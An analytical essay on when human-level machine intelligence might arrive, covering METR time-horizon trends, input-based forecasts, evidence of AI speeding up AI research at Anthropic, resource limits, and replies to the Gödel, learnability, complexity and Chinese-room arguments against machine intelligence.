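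To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and it was running out of them. No task in the suite was over 30 hours long, and only 31 were eight hours or longer. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the lengths of the other 26.

With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result substantially. When METR recalculated using only its private tasks, about 85% of the suite, the Opus 4.6 horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Most of that drop came from excluding four public research problems, on which Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its attempts and the previous Claude model passed at most half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects the drop is mostly noise from the small sample.

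Very easy tasks also affect the estimate. Models sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures flatten the curve. When METR counted every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a pass, the curve became steeper. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's results had only improved, and nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

The estimates of human time are also rough. According to METR's analysis, about 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Tasks with the longest estimates tend to be overestimated, so the true horizons of the strongest models are probably somewhat shorter than measured. One correction would cut them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut as small as zero or as large as 60%.

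METR replaced the old suite on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

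METR also added open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Extending the line

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after t months is

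H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the number of months per doubling. METR's first study put d at about seven months, based on models released from 2019 to 2025. The rate has been quicker lately. On the expanded suite METR found a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024, before it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026. Changing the tasks had itself changed the trend, since METR's old suite gave 165 days for models since 2023. The new tasks lowered the scores of two versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepened the line.

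From 16 hours in May 2026, the horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a work-month of 167 hours, because 16 × 2^3.4 ≈ 167. That would take about 24 months at the original rate of one doubling every 7 months, or 12 months at the November rate of one every 3.6 months, so the horizon would reach a work-month in May 2028 or May 2027. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7 doublings away, which would take 49 months at the slower rate or 25 at the faster one, so the horizon would reach it in mid-2030 or mid-2028.

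The November results are only a rough check on the trend, because the suites contain different tasks. Six months after May, the formula gives 29 hours at the slow rate and 51 at the fast one, and a working week falls between them.

Nobody knows why the line should be straight. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four measures, including METR's horizon. The best fit for those three used two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working. The reasoning models' line rose two to three times as fast. A change in how companies trained their models had steepened the trend, and forecasters could not have predicted this from the earlier data. Another change could make the trend steeper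 or flatter.

Critics often object that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability, and that software engineers may oversee projects for months or years. Requiring higher reliability does delay the projection. The curve for Mythos, taken literally, puts its 99% horizon at about four minutes, which is 14.8 doublings from a work-year, compared with 7 from its 50% horizon. Even at the original rate of one doubling every seven months, 14.8 doublings would take less than nine years. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and one broken task could ruin the estimate.

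The doubling time hardly matters for a forecast about 2076. The horizon would grow from 16 hours to a work-year within fifty years even if it doubled only once every seven years, twelve times slower than the original rate. The forecast depends on whether the growth continues at all and on whether long horizons on METR's tasks mean human-level work.

METR's critics focus on its tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people who set the task times were a small, unrepresentative sample, and quotes METR's list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program marks every answer, which leaves little room for judgement, and the AI never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Resources are rarely tight, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of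 marking it automatically.

### Forecasts built from inputs

Another method is to estimate the inputs needed to build an AI system and project when they will be available. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which tried to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, how fast better algorithms would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper and how much somebody would be willing to spend. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount of computing first exceeds the required amount.

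The first estimate draws on biology. The low anchor is the computation a brain does in a billion seconds, or 32 years, which is about 10²⁴ operations if it does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ a second. The high anchor is the computation done by every nervous system over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra put most weight on anchors in between, which assume a network about the size of a brain and apply what engineers knew about training neural networks. These anchors depend on how long the network must act before it learns whether it did well, from seconds to years.

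The report's median date was around 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because she now thought a system that could speed up AI research would be enough to bring about the other changes, and partly because training on short tasks looked more likely to suffice. The low anchor was a poor predictor by itself. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, some twenty times a human lifetime's worth, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. The estimate is hard to refute because its ends are seventeen powers of ten apart. It is mainly useful for showing that the date depends on a few quantities people can argue about separately.

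The AI Futures Project's model has a similar core but adds a feedback loop. It tracks effective compute, which is the amount of computing adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computing doubles the effective compute of the same chips. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the project used METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. Such a coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In the feedback loop, AI that helps with research speeds up improvements in algorithms, which raises effective compute and produces AI that helps even more.

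The forecast date depends heavily on how much AI speeds up AI research before full automation. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* put the decisive steps in 2027. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, and adds that the model allowed for power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. By mid-2026 the forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

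Zvi reports that in November 2026 all the project's forecasters said a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), one that can fully automate AI research, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Zvi puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

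Over nineteen months, the group's central dates moved several years later, then most of the way back. Shifts of that size would badly confuse somebody planning for 2028, but the earliest and latest of these dates both fall early in a fifty-year period. A forecaster who doubts either one needs a reason to think the model is wrong as a whole.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The biggest reason the forecasters changed their forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with access to benchmark results for unreleased models, data on computing and algorithms, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

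Its central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, lists three of them as having finished training between July and October.

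METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. On the simplest reading, if the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI's help Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Staff gave far larger numbers in informal polls on the company's chat system, where users of its strongest internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a company's gain. The two figures can both be right. If half of a project is spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the other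 half 12 times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The public has to trust METR's judgement, and METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

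The 1.9 could be too high for forecasting. The index favours tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025, the baseline, may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that part of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes the 80% look less secure, but it doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, experiments and data without training its models on more computing power.

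The speed-up could also grow. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Cotra, who works at METR but did not write the report, concluded from it that Anthropic has probably already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, according to Zvi's review.

### From benchmarks to real work

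The strongest evidence for slower progress is the data OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure has been adjusted upward for vague or impossible requests and for faults in the tools. The task lengths estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

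Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to each task. An expert in the area might finish up to ten times faster, so a "ten-hour" benchmark task may take a specialist one hour. The remaining three- or fourfold gap presumably comes from the messiness of real work.

A 41-fold gap is 5.4 doublings, or a delay of between nineteen months and a little over three years at the rates above. The table shows the same projection starting from each of these measurements. Its last column gives the longest constant doubling time that would still reach a 2,000-hour task by 2076.

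| Starting point in 2026 | Doublings to a work-year | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each | Slowest rate that reaches it by 2076 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success: 16 hours | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months | Every 7.2 years |
| METR's tasks, 80% success: 3.1 hours | 9.3 | 34 months | 65 months | Every 5.4 years |
| OpenAI's own tasks, 80% success: 16 minutes | 12.9 | 46 months | 90 months | Every 3.9 years |
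| Google's own tasks, 80% success: 9 minutes | 13.7 | 49 months | 96 months | Every 3.6 years |

Naam accepts that steady exponential growth would soon close such gaps, but argues that growth is much slower in real work, citing as evidence that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success fell further behind the forecasts between June and October. If that horizon keeps growing slowly, the delay will be far longer than three years.

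Other figures from the same company support the opposite conclusion. In *Research acceleration*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Mythos curve gives about 80% for a three-hour benchmark task, so the agents clearly do worse on real work. But if the success curve for OpenAI's tasks has the same slope, the rise from 23% to 46% means that the horizon became about three and a half times as long in seven months. That is a doubling roughly every four months, close to METR's rate.

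Agents may be getting better at longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, in which case the 50% horizon would grow much faster than the 80% horizon. The mix of tasks may also have changed, since researchers tend to give harder tasks to agents they trust more. Success rates also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

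Freelance work provides a measure of AI capability from outside the AI companies. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. A project counted as complete only if the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

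That is a large rise for thirteen months, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that progress happens only on benchmarks a program can score. The agents still fail most of the projects, though. Freelance projects also start from a finished brief and end in a deliverable, so they do not test whether an agent can decide what the client needs.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the main thing to watch is a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. They also expect people and organisations to adapt slowly, and think this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. Kapoor told reporters that the models' weak results on METR's new open-ended tasks were no surprise, according to Newsroom America.

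One cause of the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, which favours a model's successful attempts, needs a quick, reliable score for each attempt. Mathematics and code supply millions of such scores. A choice of research direction may not show results for two years, and even then people disagree about whether it was a good one. If that is the obstacle, models could reach a work-year horizon on checkable tasks around 2030 while the best human researchers still choose the questions.

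### Limits on computing, power and data

Past trends in capability depended on companies buying several times more computing each year, which they can't keep doing for decades. If the largest training run costs $5 billion and the cost doubles every year, it will pass $300 billion after six years. That is about 1% of the yearly output of the United States, the share at which Cotra's 2020 report assumed spending would level off. After that, computing would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper and the economy grew.

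Electricity supply and chip manufacturing may set the limit sooner. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI named these as the tightest constraints, but judged that developers could probably train a model by 2030 with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, a jump as big as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Its analysis stopped at 2030, and METR's study of Anthropic extended only a year ahead, so neither is much guide to the 2040s.

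One source of recent growth, the shift of computing toward reinforcement learning, will run out earlier. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that the horizon would return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. A company that uses 2% of its computing for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 25-fold by raising the share to half, without buying more chips, but it can do so only once. As of November 2026, METR's figures showed no slowdown.

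A crude calculation suggests how these limits would affect a fifty-year forecast. Cotra assumed that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If the horizon doubled only that often, starting from OpenAI's sixteen minutes, it would reach a work-year after 32 years, in 2058. Better algorithms would bring the date forward, but by less if progress in algorithms also depends on ever larger experiments, as it may.

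Data is also a limit, because models have already trained on much of the good text online. Reinforcement learning compensates by training models on their own attempts at tasks, which works wherever a program can grade the attempts. When only an experienced person can judge the work, the amount of training signal grows with the hours such people spend judging it, unless AI learns to judge it well.

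## Checking the arguments that human-level machines are impossible

Shortages of chips, power or data could delay human-level machine intelligence by decades. Three well-known arguments are meant to show that such a machine is impossible, or too hard to build in any period worth forecasting. If one of them is sound, the surveys and trend lines hardly matter, and the probability of such a machine by 2076 is close to zero. The philosopher John Searle's claim that computers handle symbols without understanding them is a separate matter, because he doesn't deny that a machine could match human behaviour.

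### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if the rules never yield both a statement and its negation. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For any such system F, Gödel showed how to write a statement G about whole numbers that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F did contain a proof of G, it would also contain a proof that G has a proof, because checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic. That second proof would amount to a proof of the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G, and G is true.

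The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this theorem separates minds from machines, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. It still has defenders. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism*, a 2025 essay on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, cites both writers in arguing that the mind is not a computer. Lucas and Penrose's argument runs roughly as follows.

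1. If a computer could do all the mathematics that a certain person can do, some formal system F would yield exactly the statements that the person can prove.
2. F is consistent, so it has no proof of its own Gödel statement G.
3. The person can see that G is true.
4. The person can therefore establish something that F cannot, so no computer matches the person.

Step 3 is the weak one. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and that conditional is itself provable in F. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper came out.

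Most mathematicians would say they know that a short list of axioms about whole numbers is free of contradictions. But F would have to capture everything that one human brain can be brought to accept as proved, including its blind spots. It might run to billions of lines, and nobody could read it and see that it was consistent. Even short systems have fooled experts. Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed self-evident, and in 1902, while his second volume was at the printer, Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. A person could therefore be equivalent to F and never be able to see that F's Gödel statement is true.

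Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every statement. But a program can withdraw statements too, and correcting errors as they turn up doesn't show that none are left. In his 1994 version of the argument, Penrose assumes that a mathematician knows both that she is the formal system F and that her reasoning is sound, and he derives a contradiction. The contradiction doesn't follow if she is F without knowing it, or if she isn't certain that her reasoning is sound.

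The argument also has little bearing on most jobs. Mathematicians could in principle derive nearly all published mathematics from one standard set of axioms, so a machine confined to those axioms could still do most of a mathematician's job, and the work of surgeons and judges doesn't involve Gödel statements at all. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the incompleteness result to large language models combined with proof-checking programs, but acknowledges in an appendix that human reasoning has the same limit if it is modeled as a finite formal system.

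Even if Penrose is right, that wouldn't make human-level machine intelligence impossible, though it would probably delay it until well after 2076. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Penrose allows that thinking may be some kind of computation, just not the kind a Turing machine (an idealised digital computer) carries out. If brains do something that digital computers can't, they do it by a physical process, and engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process.

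### Whether learning human behaviour takes too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought is a form of computation, and so that a program with human abilities exists in principle. They argue that nobody could find it by machine learning in a feasible amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She can collect as many error-free samples of human behaviour as she likes, each of them a situation s paired with something a person did in it, b. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and she knows that a suitable program of limited size exists. Her task is to find, with a reasonable chance of success, a program A for which

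Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of ten, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has only to do slightly better than that. In outline, the proof is:

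1. To build a human-like AI by machine learning is to solve this problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning.
2. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would also give a fast method for another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance.
3. Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast method.
4. So AI-by-Learning has none either.

"Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In Perfect-vs-Chance, we are given examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must decide whether some short program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We are promised that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, given assumptions that most experts believe but nobody has proved.

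The link in step 2 works by giving the examples to Ingenia's learning method, testing the resulting program on fresh examples, repeating this many times and keeping the best program. A perfect program exists if and only if the best one beats the coin. A fast learning method would therefore quickly solve a problem that has no fast solution. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built within "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems decoys.

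Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds that the proof goes wrong by changing the source of the samples. In step 1 the samples record human behaviour, but in step 2 they can be any data that a fast program can generate. That program might produce its answers with a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure designed to look random, which no learner could be expected to cope with. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Recorded chess moves, for instance, have to fit the rules of chess. A method could learn from human behaviour very well and be useless on scrambled data, so a fast method for learning human behaviour wouldn't give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved only that no method learns everything, which computer scientists already knew.

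The same proof would rule out things that machines already do. It uses no facts about people, so one can replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify the photographs. A neural network learned to do so in 2012. Guerzhoy's simplest example is sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same reading of the proof makes this task intractable too, though a few lines of code can do it.

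van Rooij and colleagues did foresee the complaint that current AI looks rather capable. Their answer is that learning can succeed where situations are very simple but cannot scale up, and that systems which seem human-like fail rigorous tests. They add that existing systems miss even the low standard in the theorem. That is hard to believe of language models. Treat a passage as the situation and the writer's next word as the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random guess is right once in 100,000 times, and language models are right enormously more often, on passages thousands of words long. Written text is only a slice of human behaviour, it is true, but van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. No finite system can strictly refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit, though it can cast doubt on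 what people infer from the theorem about actual machines.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered it. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned. A repaired proof might exist, but it would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks did well on photographs because their design suits natural images. Children presumably have biases that suit human language, since they learn it from a few years of listening, and nobody has proved that engineers can't find biases as good.

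Guerzhoy adds that evolution, a physical process, has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either the standard assumptions about intractability are wrong or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A defender of the theorem could fairly reply that evolution did not have to produce any particular behaviour, whereas Ingenia has to match behaviour that already exists.

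AI companies don't have to match human behaviour. Every milestone used in forecasting concerns how well a machine does the work, and none requires it to work the way a person would. A chess program that beats every grandmaster with moves no human would consider fails Ingenia's standard but would count as progress towards HLMI. So even a repaired version of the theorem would show at most that no machine will behave like us, which is far from showing that no machine will do what we can do.

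### Whether the brain is too complex to model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the boldest claim of the three. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They hold that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person, and they compare the project to building a perpetual motion machine. Their foreword lays out the argument much like this:

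1. AGI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, one needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

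They use "complex system" to mean something like turbulent water, whose behaviour depends on its whole history and its surroundings. Averaging over time loses information that matters, and small errors in a prediction grow exponentially. Few scientists would dispute step 5.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist who taught at the same university as Smith, disputes step 2. He says that the goal of AGI is something functionally equivalent to a brain, and that recreating the brain is at most one way to achieve it. A program can compute the same results as a person without following the same procedure. It also doesn't need to match any particular person, since human abilities vary widely and a machine only has to fall within their range. Nobody can predict exactly what a colleague will say, but a company can still function with a different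 colleague who says something else.

Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of AGI supports Rapaport here. It covers any system that matches human intelligence or copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. The second half doesn't mention brains, so step 2 needs a separate proof that only an emulated brain could cope.

Rapaport also separates two meanings of "nobody can" in step 4. The weaker is that nobody now knows a mathematical method that would work, and the stronger is that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the stronger one, and give the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Its evidence is a survey of methods that don't work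 and the opinion of eminent physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, that no better ones will come.

They have replied to Rapaport that they never required perfect emulation, because mathematics gives no way to model such a system at any level of exactness, not even a parrot solving a problem it hasn't met before. They add that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.

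The argument then depends mainly on step 3, which fits badly with how engineers make neural networks. Nobody writes down a model of conversation before training a language model, and engineers often can't predict what the trained network will do until they test it. In the same reply, Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that there is no mathematical model of how a tyre slows a car by friction, and that a test of a machine need not be mathematical. If engineers can make tyres by trial and measurement, it isn't clear why they couldn't in principle make intelligent machines the same way, though it may be much harder.

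Some of what the book rules out has come close to happening. Rapaport quotes its claim that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network that responds appropriately in any conversation. Its examples of inevitable failure include a machine that misses a pun and one that answers an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Chatbots now explain most puns and tell people with chest pain to call an ambulance, though they still make mistakes. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and applies it to language models such as ChatGPT. Landgrebe and Smith regard these models as narrow AI, like a program that plays Go better than any human, because they think such systems cannot deal with anything truly new. Experiments can test that claim separately from the book's argument about the mathematics of turbulence.

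### Not without a breakthrough

University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith think that revolution is impossible too. Many people say only that human-level machines will require a fundamental breakthrough, and about half of the AI researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll shared this view.

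How much the weaker claim delays human-level machines depends on how long breakthroughs take. Suppose one breakthrough is needed, that it could come at any time with an average wait of w years, and that engineers then need ten years to turn it into a working system. The chance of success within fifty years is 1 − e^(−40/w), which is 55% if the average wait is 50 years and 18% if it is 200 years. For the chance to fall below 5%, the average wait would have to exceed about 780 years.

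She can reach that conclusion more easily by arguing that several breakthroughs are needed and that each depends on the one before. If three are needed and each takes 50 years on average, the chance within fifty years falls to about 5%. But she would have to name them beforehand. Otherwise she could call any advance that works, such as the training methods that produced reasoning models, a breakthrough after it happened, and her claim could never be proved wrong.

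## Weighing the argument that simulation is not understanding

The arguments from Gödel's theorem, learning and the brain's complexity all concern things machines will supposedly never be able to do. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, conceded that machines could have all those abilities. He supposed that a computer could answer questions in Chinese as well as any native speaker, and argued that it would still understand nothing.

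Searle was responding to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote at Yale. In one of their stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program had a stored outline of what usually happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story leaves that out. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understands the story and also explains how people understand stories. Searle called this position strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

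### The man in the room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are meaningless squiggles to him. People outside hand him three batches of Chinese writing, along with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, they call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call the symbols he returns "answers" and the English rules "the program".

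In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers equally well. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but in the Chinese one he knows only which squiggle comes after which.

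Searle concludes that running the program didn't make him understand Chinese, and that it doesn't make a computer understand Chinese either, because the computer has nothing that he lacks. He says the computer's understanding is zero, not partial like his own understanding of German.

Searle argued that running the right program is never enough by itself to produce thought, whatever the hardware. People sometimes misread his story as showing that no machine could think, but he held that brains are machines and that they think. He also allowed that engineers might one day build an artificial brain, perhaps with a different chemistry. Whether that chemistry would work was, for him, an empirical question, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

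In 1984 Searle restated the argument with explicit premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives roughly as follows:

1. Programs are purely formal. They handle symbols by their form, without regard to what the symbols mean.
2. Human minds have contents. A thought is about something, such as a hamburger.
3. Form by itself neither amounts to content nor is enough to produce it.
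4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

The room is his evidence for premise 3. The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody, in which recipes are purely formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so carrying out a recipe isn't enough to make a cake. The reasoning in the parody fails because it confuses the recipe on paper with the cook's use of it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. But a running program is a physical process in which each state of a machine causes the next.

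Searle anticipated this answer. He argued that the same program could run on water pipes, or on a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones, so anything the physical process adds must come from the particular material. But the pattern of causes might matter instead, and the pipes, the stones and the computer chip would all share it. Premise 3 depends on the Chinese room to rule out this possibility.

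### Four replies and how they stand

Searle had tried the argument on AI researchers before he published it, and he printed their objections with his answers. According to the systems reply, the man is part of a larger system that also includes the rule book, his notes and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do every calculation in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

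Critics think that even if Searle memorised the rules, the Chinese answers wouldn't be his. The philosopher David Cole observes that if somebody asked Searle in Chinese how tall he was and what he had for breakfast, the replies would come from the program and wouldn't describe him. If the rules also covered Korean, the Korean replies might show different memories and opinions, and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Cole infers that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, much as one computer can run several characters in a video game.

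Searle complains that the only reason to believe in this extra mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also processes information under some description, and nobody thinks it understands anything. The complaint is fair, but the Chinese room still isn't a proof. If any understanding would belong to the whole system rather than to the man, his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence that there isn't any. The systems reply undercuts Searle's evidence in this way, but it gives no evidence that the system does understand.

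The robot reply is that a computer with cameras, arms and legs could learn what a hamburger is as a child does, by seeing and handling one. Searle answers that a camera would only send him more symbols. He could sit inside the robot's head, receiving symbols from the camera and handing out symbols that move its legs, without knowing where the symbols came from or what they did.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that the man in the robot wouldn't understand, but thought this showed only that a man with a rule book is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the world. Many philosophers have since come to believe that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with the things they stand for. On that theory, a robot could mean something by "hamburger" even though the isolated room could not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle resisted the theory and continued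 to tie meaning to consciousness. He is still right on a smaller point, because anyone who says the machine needs a camera to understand concedes that running the program isn't enough by itself.

In the brain-simulator reply, the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by replacing the rule book with a set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man turn valves until Chinese answers come out. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand Chinese. If they don't, copying the pattern of firings leaves out the brain's power to cause understanding.

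Searle's evidence is weaker in this case. In the original Chinese room he could report that he didn't understand Chinese, but here he relies on the feeling that plumbing can't understand. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who work on the brain, point out that no single neuron understands English, although the whole brain does. They compare Searle to somebody who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves.

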